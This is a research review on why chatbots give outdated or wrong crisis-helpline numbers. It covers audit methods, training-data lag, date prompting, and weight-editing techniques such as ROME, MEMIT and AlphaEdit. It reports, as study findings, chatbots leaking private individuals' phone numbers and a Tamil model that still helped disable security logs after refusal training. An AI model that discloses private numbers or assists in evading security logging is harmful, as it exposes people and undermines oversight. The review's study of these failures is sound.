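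Suitability is hard to grade because it depends on how urgent the danger is. For someone in imminent danger, Rein and colleagues counted a route to help as adequate only if it meant a crisis line, an emergency service or getting another person there physically. At lower risk, they accepted any route to human help. An AI model coded the conversations first, and one of the researchers then coded 20 of them without seeing its answers. The two agreed on whether the danger was imminent in just 14 conversations, and in the other six only the researcher judged it imminent. The researchers therefore did not break down their results by urgency.

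None of these audits reports how often chatbots invented numbers. Van Meter and colleagues recorded whether a reply included the number of any crisis hotline, and the counsellors who graded the replies about a suicidal friend made a similar yes-or-no judgment. Under that kind of scoring, a number with two digits swapped would pass unless the grader checked it. Chatbots are also least likely to invent numbers for well-known American lines, because the real ones appear so often in training data. An auditor looking for invented numbers would do better to ask about small services in small countries.

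### Model, search or banner

An audit's result also depends on which part of the product the testers used. In a chatbot app, the model answers from its weights, sometimes with search results, and follows the operator's system prompt. The app may also add a banner of crisis resources that the model did not write. A person who sees a wrong number in the app usually cannot tell which of these sources it came from. Testers who use the developer interface, through which programmers send text to a model, may never see the banner.

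OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access, which let it compare models in the consumer apps and through the developer interface. It found that, apart from the resource banners, models were not generally safer in the apps. The banners matter for referral facts because they may show a number that the reply leaves out. RAND and Rein and colleagues did not test the consumer apps, so they may have counted omissions that a banner would have filled. In The Verge's second test of Ash, however, a correct banner appeared beside a reply that still gave the wrong country's number.

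Overall scores can also hide what changed between model versions. Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on DistressBench (0.716 against 0.694) because it gave fewer empty replies. On the conversations that both models answered, the newer model scored lower (0.726 against 0.749).

An auditor could separate these parts by asking the same question through the developer interface with search off, then with search on, and then in the app from more than one country. If a number is wrong only with search off, the error probably comes from the weights. If it is wrong only in the app, the system prompt or the location setting is more likely the cause. Hart tried a small version of this approach with a VPN, which revealed more about the cause of wrong-place errors than the larger counts did.

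Results also go out of date quickly. RAND ran its test in October 2024 and published it ten months later. The two-phase study of 988 came out in August 2025, 29 months after it tested Bard, which Google had since renamed Gemini. Meta AI changed its answer while Hart was still working on his article. By the time Rein and colleagues questioned their 25 models again about the items the models had missed, the service they used had withdrawn three of the models.

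The audits' coverage is also narrow. Elbarbary and colleagues found no cross-cultural evaluation in any of the 11 studies they reviewed, and DistressBench is only in English. A low error rate in these tests is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will answer correctly for someone who asks in Turkish or Tagalog, or who lives where the only helpline has a single web page. None of these audits tested rules that vary by place. Rules on medicines would suit such a test because the correct answer to a question about buying naloxone differs between London and Toronto, and an auditor could check each answer against the regulator's page.

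The main limitation of these audits is that auditors grade text, and none of the audits reports that anyone dialled the numbers the chatbots gave. At best, a grader compares a chatbot's number with a published one, which may itself be out of date. For example, a grader who relied on the Kansas City directory's entry for NEDA would mark a chatbot correct for giving the number of a helpline that closed in 2023.

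## Laboratory studies of dated and local facts in weights

An audit of a chatbot app rarely shows whether a wrong number came from the model's weights. Laboratory researchers can often find out because they can turn search off and, for a few openly documented models, search the training text. Their experiments show that a model can keep giving an old fact years after the fact changed, even when the model has learned the new one.

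### Old text and the effective cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured the effective cutoff of several models for a single source, Wikipedia. Their method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first fragment, p₂ to the second and so on up to N fragments, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

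Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A model that gives every fragment a one-in-ten chance scores 10, and text that resembles its training data scores lower. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran the opening of every version through each model and averaged the scores by month. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

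Three models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, best matched Wikipedia articles as they stood in March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the dataset. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched the articles as they stood in mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. First, most developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and each new release of it includes a lot of old text. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data matched versions from before 2023. Second, developers try to delete duplicates, but their software missed copies that differed only in spacing or a few edits. One dataset left out wikipedia.org but still contained Wikipedia articles copied onto other sites. A helpline's old number, repeated on hundreds of school and charity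 pages, is likely to remain in training data in the same way.

Deliberately repeating a source in the training data can make a model's effective cutoff later. The Pile includes its Wikipedia copy three times, and a model trained without the extra copies had an earlier effective cutoff. Making the model larger did not change the cutoff.

Newer models show the same lag. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on five models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, all with data ending in December 2023. The best-matching month was 37 to 63 months before that cutoff. All five models are small by current standards, with 1 to 8 billion weights.

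Those researchers wanted to estimate when the training data ended, so they counted the gap as an error and proposed a different test. They gave a model words such as "In 2024 there" and checked whether it predicted "was" or a present or future verb such as "will". The year at which the tense switched differed from the true end of the data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for perplexity. Both results can be right, because a model may have learned its verb tenses from 2023 text but the content of many Wikipedia articles from their 2019 versions. The year at which the tense switches is therefore a poor guide to the age of the phone numbers a model gives.

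A gap of this size would matter for referrals. If a model knew the crisis lines of 170 countries as of 55 months before its cutoff, and 5% changed each year, the lines for about 35 countries would already be out of date at the cutoff. However, the lag for helplines could be shorter or longer than for Wikipedia. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also found that a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff.

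### 1,000 old pages and 50 new ones

The simplest assumption is that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text. If a charity's old number appears on 1,000 training pages and its new number on 50, the model would give the old number a probability of 1,000/1,050, or 95.2%. A chatbot that always picks the most likely answer would then give the old number every time.

The next model in this example has a cutoff one year later. Its developer has collected another 50 pages with the new number, but the 1,000 old pages are still online or in the archive, so the new number's probability rises to only 9.1%. At 50 pages a year, the new pages would take another 18 years to equal the old ones in number. Cleaning the data could help much more than waiting. If the 1,000 old pages are mostly copies of 100 distinct pages, deleting the copies raises the new number's probability considerably,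 and repeating the new pages raises it further.

| Training text | Old-number pages | New-number pages | Probability of the new number |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first collected | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| Cutoff one year later | 1,000 | 100 | 9.1% |
| First collection, with copies removed | 100 | 50 | 33.3% |
| Copies removed, new pages included three times | 100 | 150 | 60.0% |

Dates in the text can also help the model give the new number. Suppose 60 of the original 1,050 pages carry a 2026 date, 40 with the new number and 20 with the old one. If the model has learned to connect dates with numbers, starting a question with "As of 2026" makes those 60 pages count most, and the new number's probability rises to about 67%. If none of the pages carries a date, adding "As of 2026" may have no effect.

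Real models do not follow frequencies exactly. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) found that a model with 86 million weights preferred correct answers to random errors 59% of the time, while smaller ones did no better than chance. That preference may not help much with outdated numbers, because every old page repeats the same digits, so the errors are not random. If the 1,000 old pages instead listed 25 local numbers on 40 pages each, the new national number would be the most likely single answer even if it appeared on only 50 pages.

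RAND found that ChatGPT still gave the older suicide hotline number 27 months after 988 launched. The finding fits this account, though only OpenAI could count the relevant pages in the training data.

### Models that know both answers

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model lacked newer answers or had learned them but still gave older ones. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, whose training data ran to September 2022, scored highest against the answers for 2019.

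One study scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many of their words matched the correct answer. The largest Llama 2 model scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022, but 55.9 when an answer from any year since 2000 counted, so many of its wrong answers had once been right. Adding "as of year 2022" and five worked examples to the prompt raised the 2022 score to 27.4.

The researchers also trained the model further on questions paired with their 2022 answers. It then scored 27.9 on different questions, with no date in the prompt. The gain was no larger for test questions that resembled the training ones, which suggests that the training mainly changed which year the model answered from, rather than teaching it new facts. The same method could also move a model to an earlier year. Training towards 2010 raised its score on that year's answers to 2.8 times the original. But 27.9 is still a low score,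 and 2019 remained the easiest year to reach.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, revisited the problem with four newer small models and 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as presidents and chief executives. They kept only the cases where a model could produce the newer name when given a date. In these cases, the models still preferred the older name 4.1% to 10.3% of the time when the question had no date. Putting a date at the start of the question corrected 61% to 81% of these errors, while asking for the current, most up-to-date fact corrected only 15% to 42%.

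The study closest to a test of local rules comes from Vietnam, which cut its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts on 1 July 2025. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province an old address was in, without giving them any documents. At least 20 models had the reform in their weights, in the sense that they gave the right new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. When the question didn't mention the reform or a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in no more than 11% of their answers. When the question began with "as of" and a recent month, six of the 20 got every answer right.

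Later releases did not reliably fix this. Of 13 Claude models, the four oldest lacked information about the reform. Seven of the other nine had it but, when asked plainly, gave the new province alone at most 10% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so about half the time.

A question that names an abolished district may prompt a model to answer with the old province, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about places under their post-reform names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers, so the wording explains much of their behaviour. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

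### Where to put the date

Many operators put today's date in the system prompt, but this often doesn't prevent outdated answers. Phan and Nguyen tested it on 12 models with reasoning off, meaning the models answered without working through the question first. Ten still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. Putting an "as of" date in the question worked better for most of the models they compared. With reasoning on, it eliminated answers that named only the old province in seven of eight models. Offering a tool that looks up the date helped little, because five of six models never called it unless instructed to. The researchers added these comparisons after their main test and ran each only once.

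van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar split. A date in the system prompt changed the year a model stated in 94.6% of their trials, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7%. A chatbot that correctly gives today's date may therefore still answer from an older one.

Adding a date to a question can also introduce errors. In questions about Vietnam, it led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to wrongly put places in a neighbouring province when their province had not changed, which cut accuracy on those places by around 20 percentage points. An operator who adds dates to questions should also test facts that have stayed the same.

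### Small countries and rarely mentioned facts

Adding a date to a prompt cannot help a model recall a fact it never learned. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a question depended on how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on them.

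Newer tests support the link with frequency, with some exceptions. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the link across languages, from early in training. *LMEnt* (2025) also found it, but its model forgot some facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in training and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer. In a sample of 700 model-written sentences, *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) found that 81% were correct when the two people or things they linked appeared together at least 20 times in a large body of text, compared with 24% when the two never appeared together. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), frequency can also make a memorised answer harder to override with text in the prompt.

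Countries differ widely in how much text they contribute. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models with more than 23,000 questions about events in 23 regions and found that they recalled more about richer and more developed regions. *ListQA* (2026) found the weakest recall for Africa and Asia in every model family and size it tested. These results concern wealth and continent, not population, so models may recall more about a small rich country than a large poor one. But a country with a single helpline and few websites is still likely to have few pages that mention the number.

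Some of those pages may never reach the model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the web pages its developers found to fill gaps in the model's knowledge were missing from its training text. The developers had never selected some of the missing pages, and their filters had removed others. A filter designed to keep good prose could easily reject a contact page that contains little more than an address and a phone number.

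The Vietnamese test shows that a model can learn the main facts of a reform without the local details. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 correctly named the new province that had absorbed each of 29 old ones. But they named the correct new ward, the smallest unit, only 40% to 65% of the time, even when the question mentioned the reform. Four other models gave the correct new province for most places, but the correct new ward for at most 4% of the places whose name had changed.

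### The language of the question

The language a person writes in affects how accurate the answer is and which country it covers. *BRoverbs* (2025) describes a test with questions about 16 countries in 13 languages. Models answered more accurately in the local language when that language was well represented online, but were often more reliable in English when the local language was not. In a crisis, someone who speaks a less widely used language may have to choose between the language they find easiest and the one that gets the better answer.

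In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested which country's rules a model assumes when the prompt doesn't name one. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance and put them to seven models in English and Chinese. Four of the models came from American developers and three from Chinese ones. The table gives the results with no system prompt added.

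| Developer's country and language of the question | US rules | Chinese rules | Several countries or general principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 69.6% |
| United States, Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 56.3% |
| China, English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 74.4% |
| China, Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |

The language of the question mattered more than where the developer was based. When Wang and Suresh told the models to give only one answer, 74.5% of the English replies used American rules and 53.3% of the Chinese replies used China's. This default would produce errors for English speakers in Lagos and Chinese speakers in Singapore, and it is consistent with the American numbers that Pichowicz's team found in many mental health apps. A helpline referral often gives a single number, so the one-answer condition may be closer to what a person in crisis sees.

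Companies that host models can add hidden instructions, so the default may not come entirely from the weights. However, the researchers ran three of the seven models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B) on their own equipment and saw the same pattern, so at least part of it probably comes from the weights.

### Exact recall of phone numbers

Most of this evidence concerns names, which are more forgiving than digits because a slightly misspelled province is still recognisable.

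*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) examined 100,000 replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model. The replies contained 2,790 different phone numbers, of which 479 (17%) appeared in the training data. The chatbot sometimes gave helpline numbers correctly, especially those that appeared more than 1,000 times in that data. When a number appeared fewer than 100 times, the chatbot almost always used it in the wrong context, for example as its own phone number. Seventy-two numbers appeared exactly once in the training data, including real people's mobile numbers.

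A more recent test found little exact recall in a much smaller model. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) counted 17 phone numbers that a multilingual model with 560 million weights reproduced exactly. Eight were in French and none in English. Results from a model that small are weak evidence of what the largest current models can recall.

Chatbots have given out private individuals' phone numbers. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a user in Britain asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and got a private individual's number. According to *Meta AI says man’s number is a company helpline*, Meta replied that the number was publicly available and shared its first five digits with the company's real helpline. The model may have memorised the number from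 the man's business website, or it may have begun the helpline's number and filled in the rest with likely digits. British mobile numbers have 11 digits, so a match on the first five leaves a million possibilities, and many of those numbers belong to someone. Gizmodo describes a similar case in which a software developer in Israel began getting customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Neither account establishes whether the number came from the model's weights or from a web search.

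The Gopher result also bears on the charity with 1,000 old pages and 50 new ones. That chatbot might have given the old number correctly, but it would probably have misused the new one even if a date in the question had steered it away from the old. Today's larger models can probably learn a number from fewer pages. If 50 pages are still too few, adding a date to the question could lead a model to invent a number instead of giving the old one, which is worse for the caller if the old line still redirects.

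## Experiments on editing the weights

A model that learned a helpline's old number from a thousand pages and the new one from fifty will probably keep giving the old one. Someone with access to the weights can try to edit in the new number instead of waiting for more web pages to list it. Researchers have tested this mostly on names and places, in models far smaller than today's leading chatbots. A single edit usually passes the standard tests, but it fails much more often when the edited model has to write out the answer itself.

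### How ROME changes one fact

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They gave it 1,000 statements to complete, such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands, and added noise to its internal representation of the subject's name. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the original values at a single spot, in a middle layer at the end of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points.

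Each layer of such a model contains a block with two large matrices of weights. ROME treats the second matrix as a lookup table. Its input, called the key, is a list of numbers that represents the subject. The matrix turns the key into another list, called the value, which encodes stored information about that subject. An edit changes the value that one key retrieves.

To find the key, the editor runs the subject's name through the model after 50 short random texts and averages the results. Next, the editor searches for a value that makes the new answer as probable as possible, with a penalty for changing how the model completes a neutral phrase about the subject. Neither step alters the weights. The last step does:

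Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ, where Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W, Ŵ | The matrix before and after the edit |
| k₁ | The key for the subject |
| v₁ | The new value, which leads the model to the new answer |
| Wk₁ | The value that the key retrieved before the edit |
| C | A summary of which keys are common, estimated from Wikipedia text; C⁻¹ is its inverse |
| Λ | The needed change in value, scaled so that the edited matrix gives exactly v₁ for k₁ |
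| ᵀ | Turns a column of numbers into a row |

The added part is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column multiplied by one row. It makes k₁ retrieve v₁ with the smallest possible total squared error in the values of the other keys.

ROME edits one fact at a time, in one direction only. If it changes the number a model gives for a named helpline, the model may still give the old answer when asked which helpline uses the new number, so the reverse fact needs a second edit. Meng and colleagues did not investigate numerical knowledge, and it is unclear how well ROME works for phone numbers.

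### How an edit to one helpline can alter another

Suppose keys and values each have two numbers. One country's helpline has the key (1, 0), and the edit must change its value by (−2, 3). If all keys count equally, C drops out of the formula, and ROME adds a matrix with the rows (−2, 0) and (3, 0). Multiplying that matrix by the key gives (−2, 3), as intended.

A similar helpline in another country has the key (0.8, 0.6). The edit wasn't meant to affect it, but the same matrix shifts its value by (−1.6, 2.4), which is 80% of the intended change. The value for a helpline with the key (0, 1) doesn't shift. Whether the model gives a different number for the second country depends on how strongly it favoured the original number before the edit.

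In general, the shift at any other key k is the intended change multiplied by this fraction:

(k₁ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The matrix C protects keys that are common in the Wikipedia sample. If the second helpline's key counts ten times as much, its shift falls from (−1.6, 2.4) to about (−0.38, 0.57). A small country's helpline that hardly appears on Wikipedia would get little of this protection. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes earlier work that is consistent with this, proposing that facts with similar internal representations are more prone to unintended change.

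### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. Its developers reported that it could handle 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. For each layer, MEMIT looks for the change that gives the smallest total error on two sets of facts, the ones to edit and a sample to keep:

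Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the matrix to add, K₁ holds the keys of the facts to edit, R holds the change required in each of their values, and K₀ holds the keys of the facts to keep, typically 100,000 of them from Wikipedia. The result is a compromise between making the edits and preserving the other facts. In the two-number example, with equal weights, MEMIT would shift the first helpline by only half the intended amount, (−1, 1.5), and the second by (−0.8, 1.2).

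*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts each weight change to directions that a sample of other facts does not use. It multiplies the change by a matrix P that removes the rest of it, so in theory the sampled facts keep exactly the same values. It also penalises changes to facts that the editor altered earlier.

In the example, an edit leaves the output for the second helpline's key, (0.8, 0.6), unchanged only if it acts along the direction at right angles to that key. If we ignore a term that keeps changes small, AlphaEdit would add a matrix with the rows (−2, 2.67) and (3, −4). This changes the first helpline by the full (−2, 3) and doesn't change the second. But a third helpline with the key (0.8, −0.6), which the sample does not include, shifts by (−3.2, 4.8), twice as much as under ROME. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and so more room for changes, but a helpline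 missing from the sample is still not guaranteed to stay unchanged.

In practice no direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free when the sampled keys barely use it.

### Success, paraphrase and locality

Most researchers judge an edit by three measures. Success is the share of edits after which the model prefers the new answer to the old one when given the wording used for the edit. The paraphrase score is the same measure with other wordings. Locality is the share of related or unrelated facts that the edit leaves unchanged. Many teams use CounterFact, a set of nearly 22,000 statements, such as one that puts the Space Needle in Paris, which are deliberately false so that a model is unlikely to have learned them in training.

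| CounterFact results (%) | Success | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, separate single edits | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT, 2,000 edits in sequence | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit, 2,000 edits in sequence | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit has a high success rate, but its edits lower locality by more than 21 points. CounterFact measures locality on subjects that share the old answer. For a helpline, the closest equivalents would be other helplines.

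These measures are also lenient for phone numbers. In the table, an edit counts as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one. The model could assign a higher probability to a third, invented number than to either of them, and the edit would still count as a success.

### When the model writes the answer itself

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edits as a user would encounter them. They collected 19,249 ordinary questions and answers, picked the questions a model got wrong, edited the model to give the right answers and asked again. Across six methods, single edits to Llama 2 worked 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

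Success varied widely around that average, depending on the method. GRACE succeeded 1.2% of the time, ROME 58.5%, and the best method, a form of fine-tuning, 61.1%. ROME did better on the newer Llama 3, at 69.1%. At that rate, the model would still give wrong answers for about three in ten of the helplines edited.

To find out why the earlier scores were so high, Yang and colleagues changed the test one step at a time on 3,000 questions. The table shows how ROME's score on Llama 3 changed.

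| How they tested the edit | ROME's score |
|---|---|
| Feed the correct answer in piece by piece, stop at its exact length, give credit for partial matches | 98.5% |
| Let the model build on its own words instead | 96.7% |
| Have another model mark each answer right or wrong | 95.4% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 47.8% |
| Put task instructions before the question as well | 55.6% |

In the usual test, if the model gets the third fragment of an answer wrong, the tester supplies the right one before asking for the fourth. With a phone number, this would hide a mistake that connects a caller to the wrong person. Partial credit is just as misleading, because a ten-digit number with one wrong digit would score 90%.

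The largest drop came when the model had to end its answer by itself. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One generated the correct date for April Fools' Day, 1 April, followed by the false claim that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Extra words after a helpline number may do no harm, but an extra digit could make the number unusable.

### Facts that should change with the edit

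When NEDA's helpline closed, the number to recommend changed, along with the hours, staff and contact methods. Someone editing a model's weights would have to change each fact separately, or change only the number and rely on the model to infer the rest.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts that should change when a related fact is edited. Leading editing methods often left these facts unchanged. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), the models did worst on questions that needed two facts. For example, to tell a student in Lyon which crisis line to call, a model has to know that Lyon is in France and know the French number.

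*MQuAKE* (2023) tested such questions with real changes, such as a new head of state. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, every method except fine-tuning produced near-perfect recall of the edited facts. But the edited models did significantly worse than the original on questions that combined an edited fact with others. Accuracy fell further when the researchers made the edits for many cases at once, up to 1,868 real ones and 3,000 invented ones. Having the model write out intermediate steps helped substantially. Many current models reason in text before answering, which may reduce this problem.

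An edit can also lead to new errors about the same subject. Meng and colleagues warned that even after a successful edit, a model "will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence". An edited model might therefore give a helpline's correct new number with invented opening hours. Meng and colleagues advised against using language models as an authority on facts in critical settings.

Editing several facts about one helpline is also difficult because ROME and MEMIT choose the key from the subject alone, so the edits share a key. If the new number needs a change of (−2, 3) and the new hours need (4, 1), a method that fits both would produce a change near the average, (1, 2), and might get neither right. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) addresses edits that share a subject. Its method, RoSE, scored 67.3% on Llama 3.1 after 20 edits in sequence and 59.2% after 40, though few helplines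 have 20 facts worth editing.

### Edits made in English

A helpline's number is the same whatever language the caller uses, but an edit made in English may not change the model's answers in other languages. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) reported this problem, and *Breaking Boundaries* (2024) found uneven results, with particular trouble in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada.

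Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, used AlphaEdit to edit Llama 3.1 8B in English, then checked whether the model preferred the new answer to the old one in five languages.

| Language of the question | Preferred the new answer (CounterFact) |
|---|---|
| English | 97.0% |
| German | 89.6% |
| Urdu | 54.1% |
| Chinese | 57.9% |
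| Hindi | 58.7% |

ROME's results were less regular, and its edits made in English did better in German than in English. The AlphaEdit figures still suggest that, for a helpline in a country where many people speak Hindi or Urdu, checking only in English would miss a large share of the failures.

The fraction from the helpline example explains much of this. Verma and colleagues calculated it for the same subject in pairs of languages. It peaked at about 0.4 between English and German, but stayed below 0.08 in every layer between English and Hindi or Urdu. A change of (−2, 3) in English would therefore be at most (−0.16, 0.24) in Hindi. Making the English edit stronger would not solve this, because the change that Hindi needs points largely in a different direction. Phone numbers might be a little easier than names, since many languages write them with the same digits, but the subject's key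 would still differ.

An editor therefore wants a high fraction between the English and Hindi names of one helpline, and a low fraction between two countries' helplines in the same language. The measurements suggest that models can show the opposite pattern. Verma and colleagues trained a model to bring its representations of different languages closer together. Edits then transferred between languages somewhat better in some cases, but the model's other abilities got somewhat worse. Until edits transfer more reliably, an editor would have to make and test each one in every language the product supports.

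### Damage after many edits

Early methods damaged models as the edits built up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time and found that the edits increasingly changed facts they weren't meant to change. Edits made with ROME worked until the model suddenly broke down. With MEMIT, the model forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME, but each edit was less likely to work in the first place.

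When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence and let the models write their own answers, every method except the fine-tuning method became nearly unusable, with an average success rate of 9.3%. Larger batches of edits helped MEMIT, but no method they tried in batches reached 30% after 1,000 edits.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's results at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, the success rate on all four models tested had fallen from at least 97% to about 49%, roughly what guessing between the old and new answers would give. GPT-J's rate recovered to 97.8% by 10,000 edits, but the researchers could not say whether the recovery was real. Llama 3 8B did not recover its other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, and it became worse at telling which requests to refuse.

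AlphaEdit barely worked on two other models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, probably because their internal layout differs from the one the method was designed for. The edited models also wrote incoherent text even at the original scale, although their scores on the usual measures looked fine. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code was the cause.

How much this matters depends on the size of the list. At an illustrative change rate of 5% a year, a list of 170 national crisis lines would need eight or nine corrections a year and take more than a century to reach 1,000 edits. A directory of 100,000 local shelters and clinics would need nearly 5,000 edits in the first year.

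*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest answer to this problem so far. Earlier methods apply each edit to a matrix that previous edits have already changed. In the worst case, the size of the weights can then grow in proportion to the number of edits, or to its logarithm if the method takes earlier edits into account. After every edit, Liu and colleagues' formula gives the same matrix as applying all the edits so far to the original weights at once. Under their assumptions, the growth stays below a fixed limit however many edits are made.

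They made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, one at a time. ZsRE, the second benchmark in the table, consists of ordinary factual questions.

| Score (%) | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 1,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.8 | 91.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Paraphrase | 54.4 | 49.0 | 89.1 | 84.5 |
| Locality | 11.3 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| MMLU | 72.5 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

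An edit counts as successful here only if the new answer is the most probable of all, which is stricter than requiring it to be more probable than the old one. The model also kept nearly all of its general knowledge, so the criticism that many edits ruin a model largely doesn't apply to this method. But about half the CounterFact edits failed when the wording changed, and locality was very low. Part of the low locality may come from the stricter scoring, since an unedited model may not put the expected answer first either.

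It is also unclear how well these edits would work when the model writes freely. The new method matches the result of editing everything in one batch, but in Yang and colleagues' test, fewer than 30% of the model's written answers were correct even after a single batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits.

The result does suggest that, for a short list of helplines, an editor can keep the original weights and a list of current corrections, and reapply all the corrections to those weights whenever the list changes. If a service returns, as the 988 option for LGBTQ+ youth did, the editor removes its correction instead of adding another.

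### Fine-tuning, and a Tamil model with two numbers

The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples. It doesn't require a theory of where the model stores a fact, but it can change much more than the editor intended. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on a single false fact at a time, the new answer held up in 96.6% of paraphrases, but locality fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. Limiting the size of the change raised locality to 78.6% but lowered the paraphrase score to 47.9%.

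When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, fine-tuning had the highest success rate, at 40.5%, but the three models kept only 0.4% to 20.4% of their answers to unrelated questions. An operator who corrected helplines this way could spoil much of what the model previously got right.

Developers more often fine-tune a model once, on a broad mix of examples that includes a few referral facts. Agaram 2.5B, a model for Tamil speakers, is a rare documented case. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) describe how they trained it from scratch and then fine-tuned it on 222,662 examples. They trained it to direct people in crisis to 14416, India's Tele-MANAS mental health helpline, and to 112, the emergency number.

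The evidence that it does so reliably is weak. Only an AI system reviewed the crisis examples. The developers used a ten-item crisis test to help choose which version to release. The released version passed, but two of the items match situations in the training examples. Even ten passes on new questions would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, since a model with that failure rate would pass all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

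Other results from the same project show how narrowly such training can work. An earlier version of the model still answered a request for help switching off a laptop's security logs after training on 47 examples of refusing it. Several rounds of targeted training improved the model's replies on some of the test items the developers had written examples for, but on 50 everyday questions outside that training, it gained seven usable replies and lost six.

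Kumaresan and colleagues say that the model "is not a crisis service" and that an application built on it should show crisis resources itself. The chat program they published does this in a footer. This advice would hold even if the training worked perfectly, because a footer appears whether or not the model recognises a crisis, and a developer can correct it without retraining the model.

### Giving the model the fact in the prompt

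Another option is to put the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. On RippleEdits, a simple version of this did better than every method that changed the weights. The model could use the fact in the prompt to answer questions, including questions about what the fact implied.

*WikiBigEdit* (2025) compared the approaches on a long series of factual updates. Retrieval far outperformed ROME, MEMIT and another editing method, but needed more computing for each answer. Among approaches that needed the same computing per answer, repeated fine-tuning with small add-on sets of weights consistently beat the more elaborate editing methods over large numbers of updates. Retrieval should need little extra computing for referral facts, because a helpline's name, number and hours fit in a line or two.

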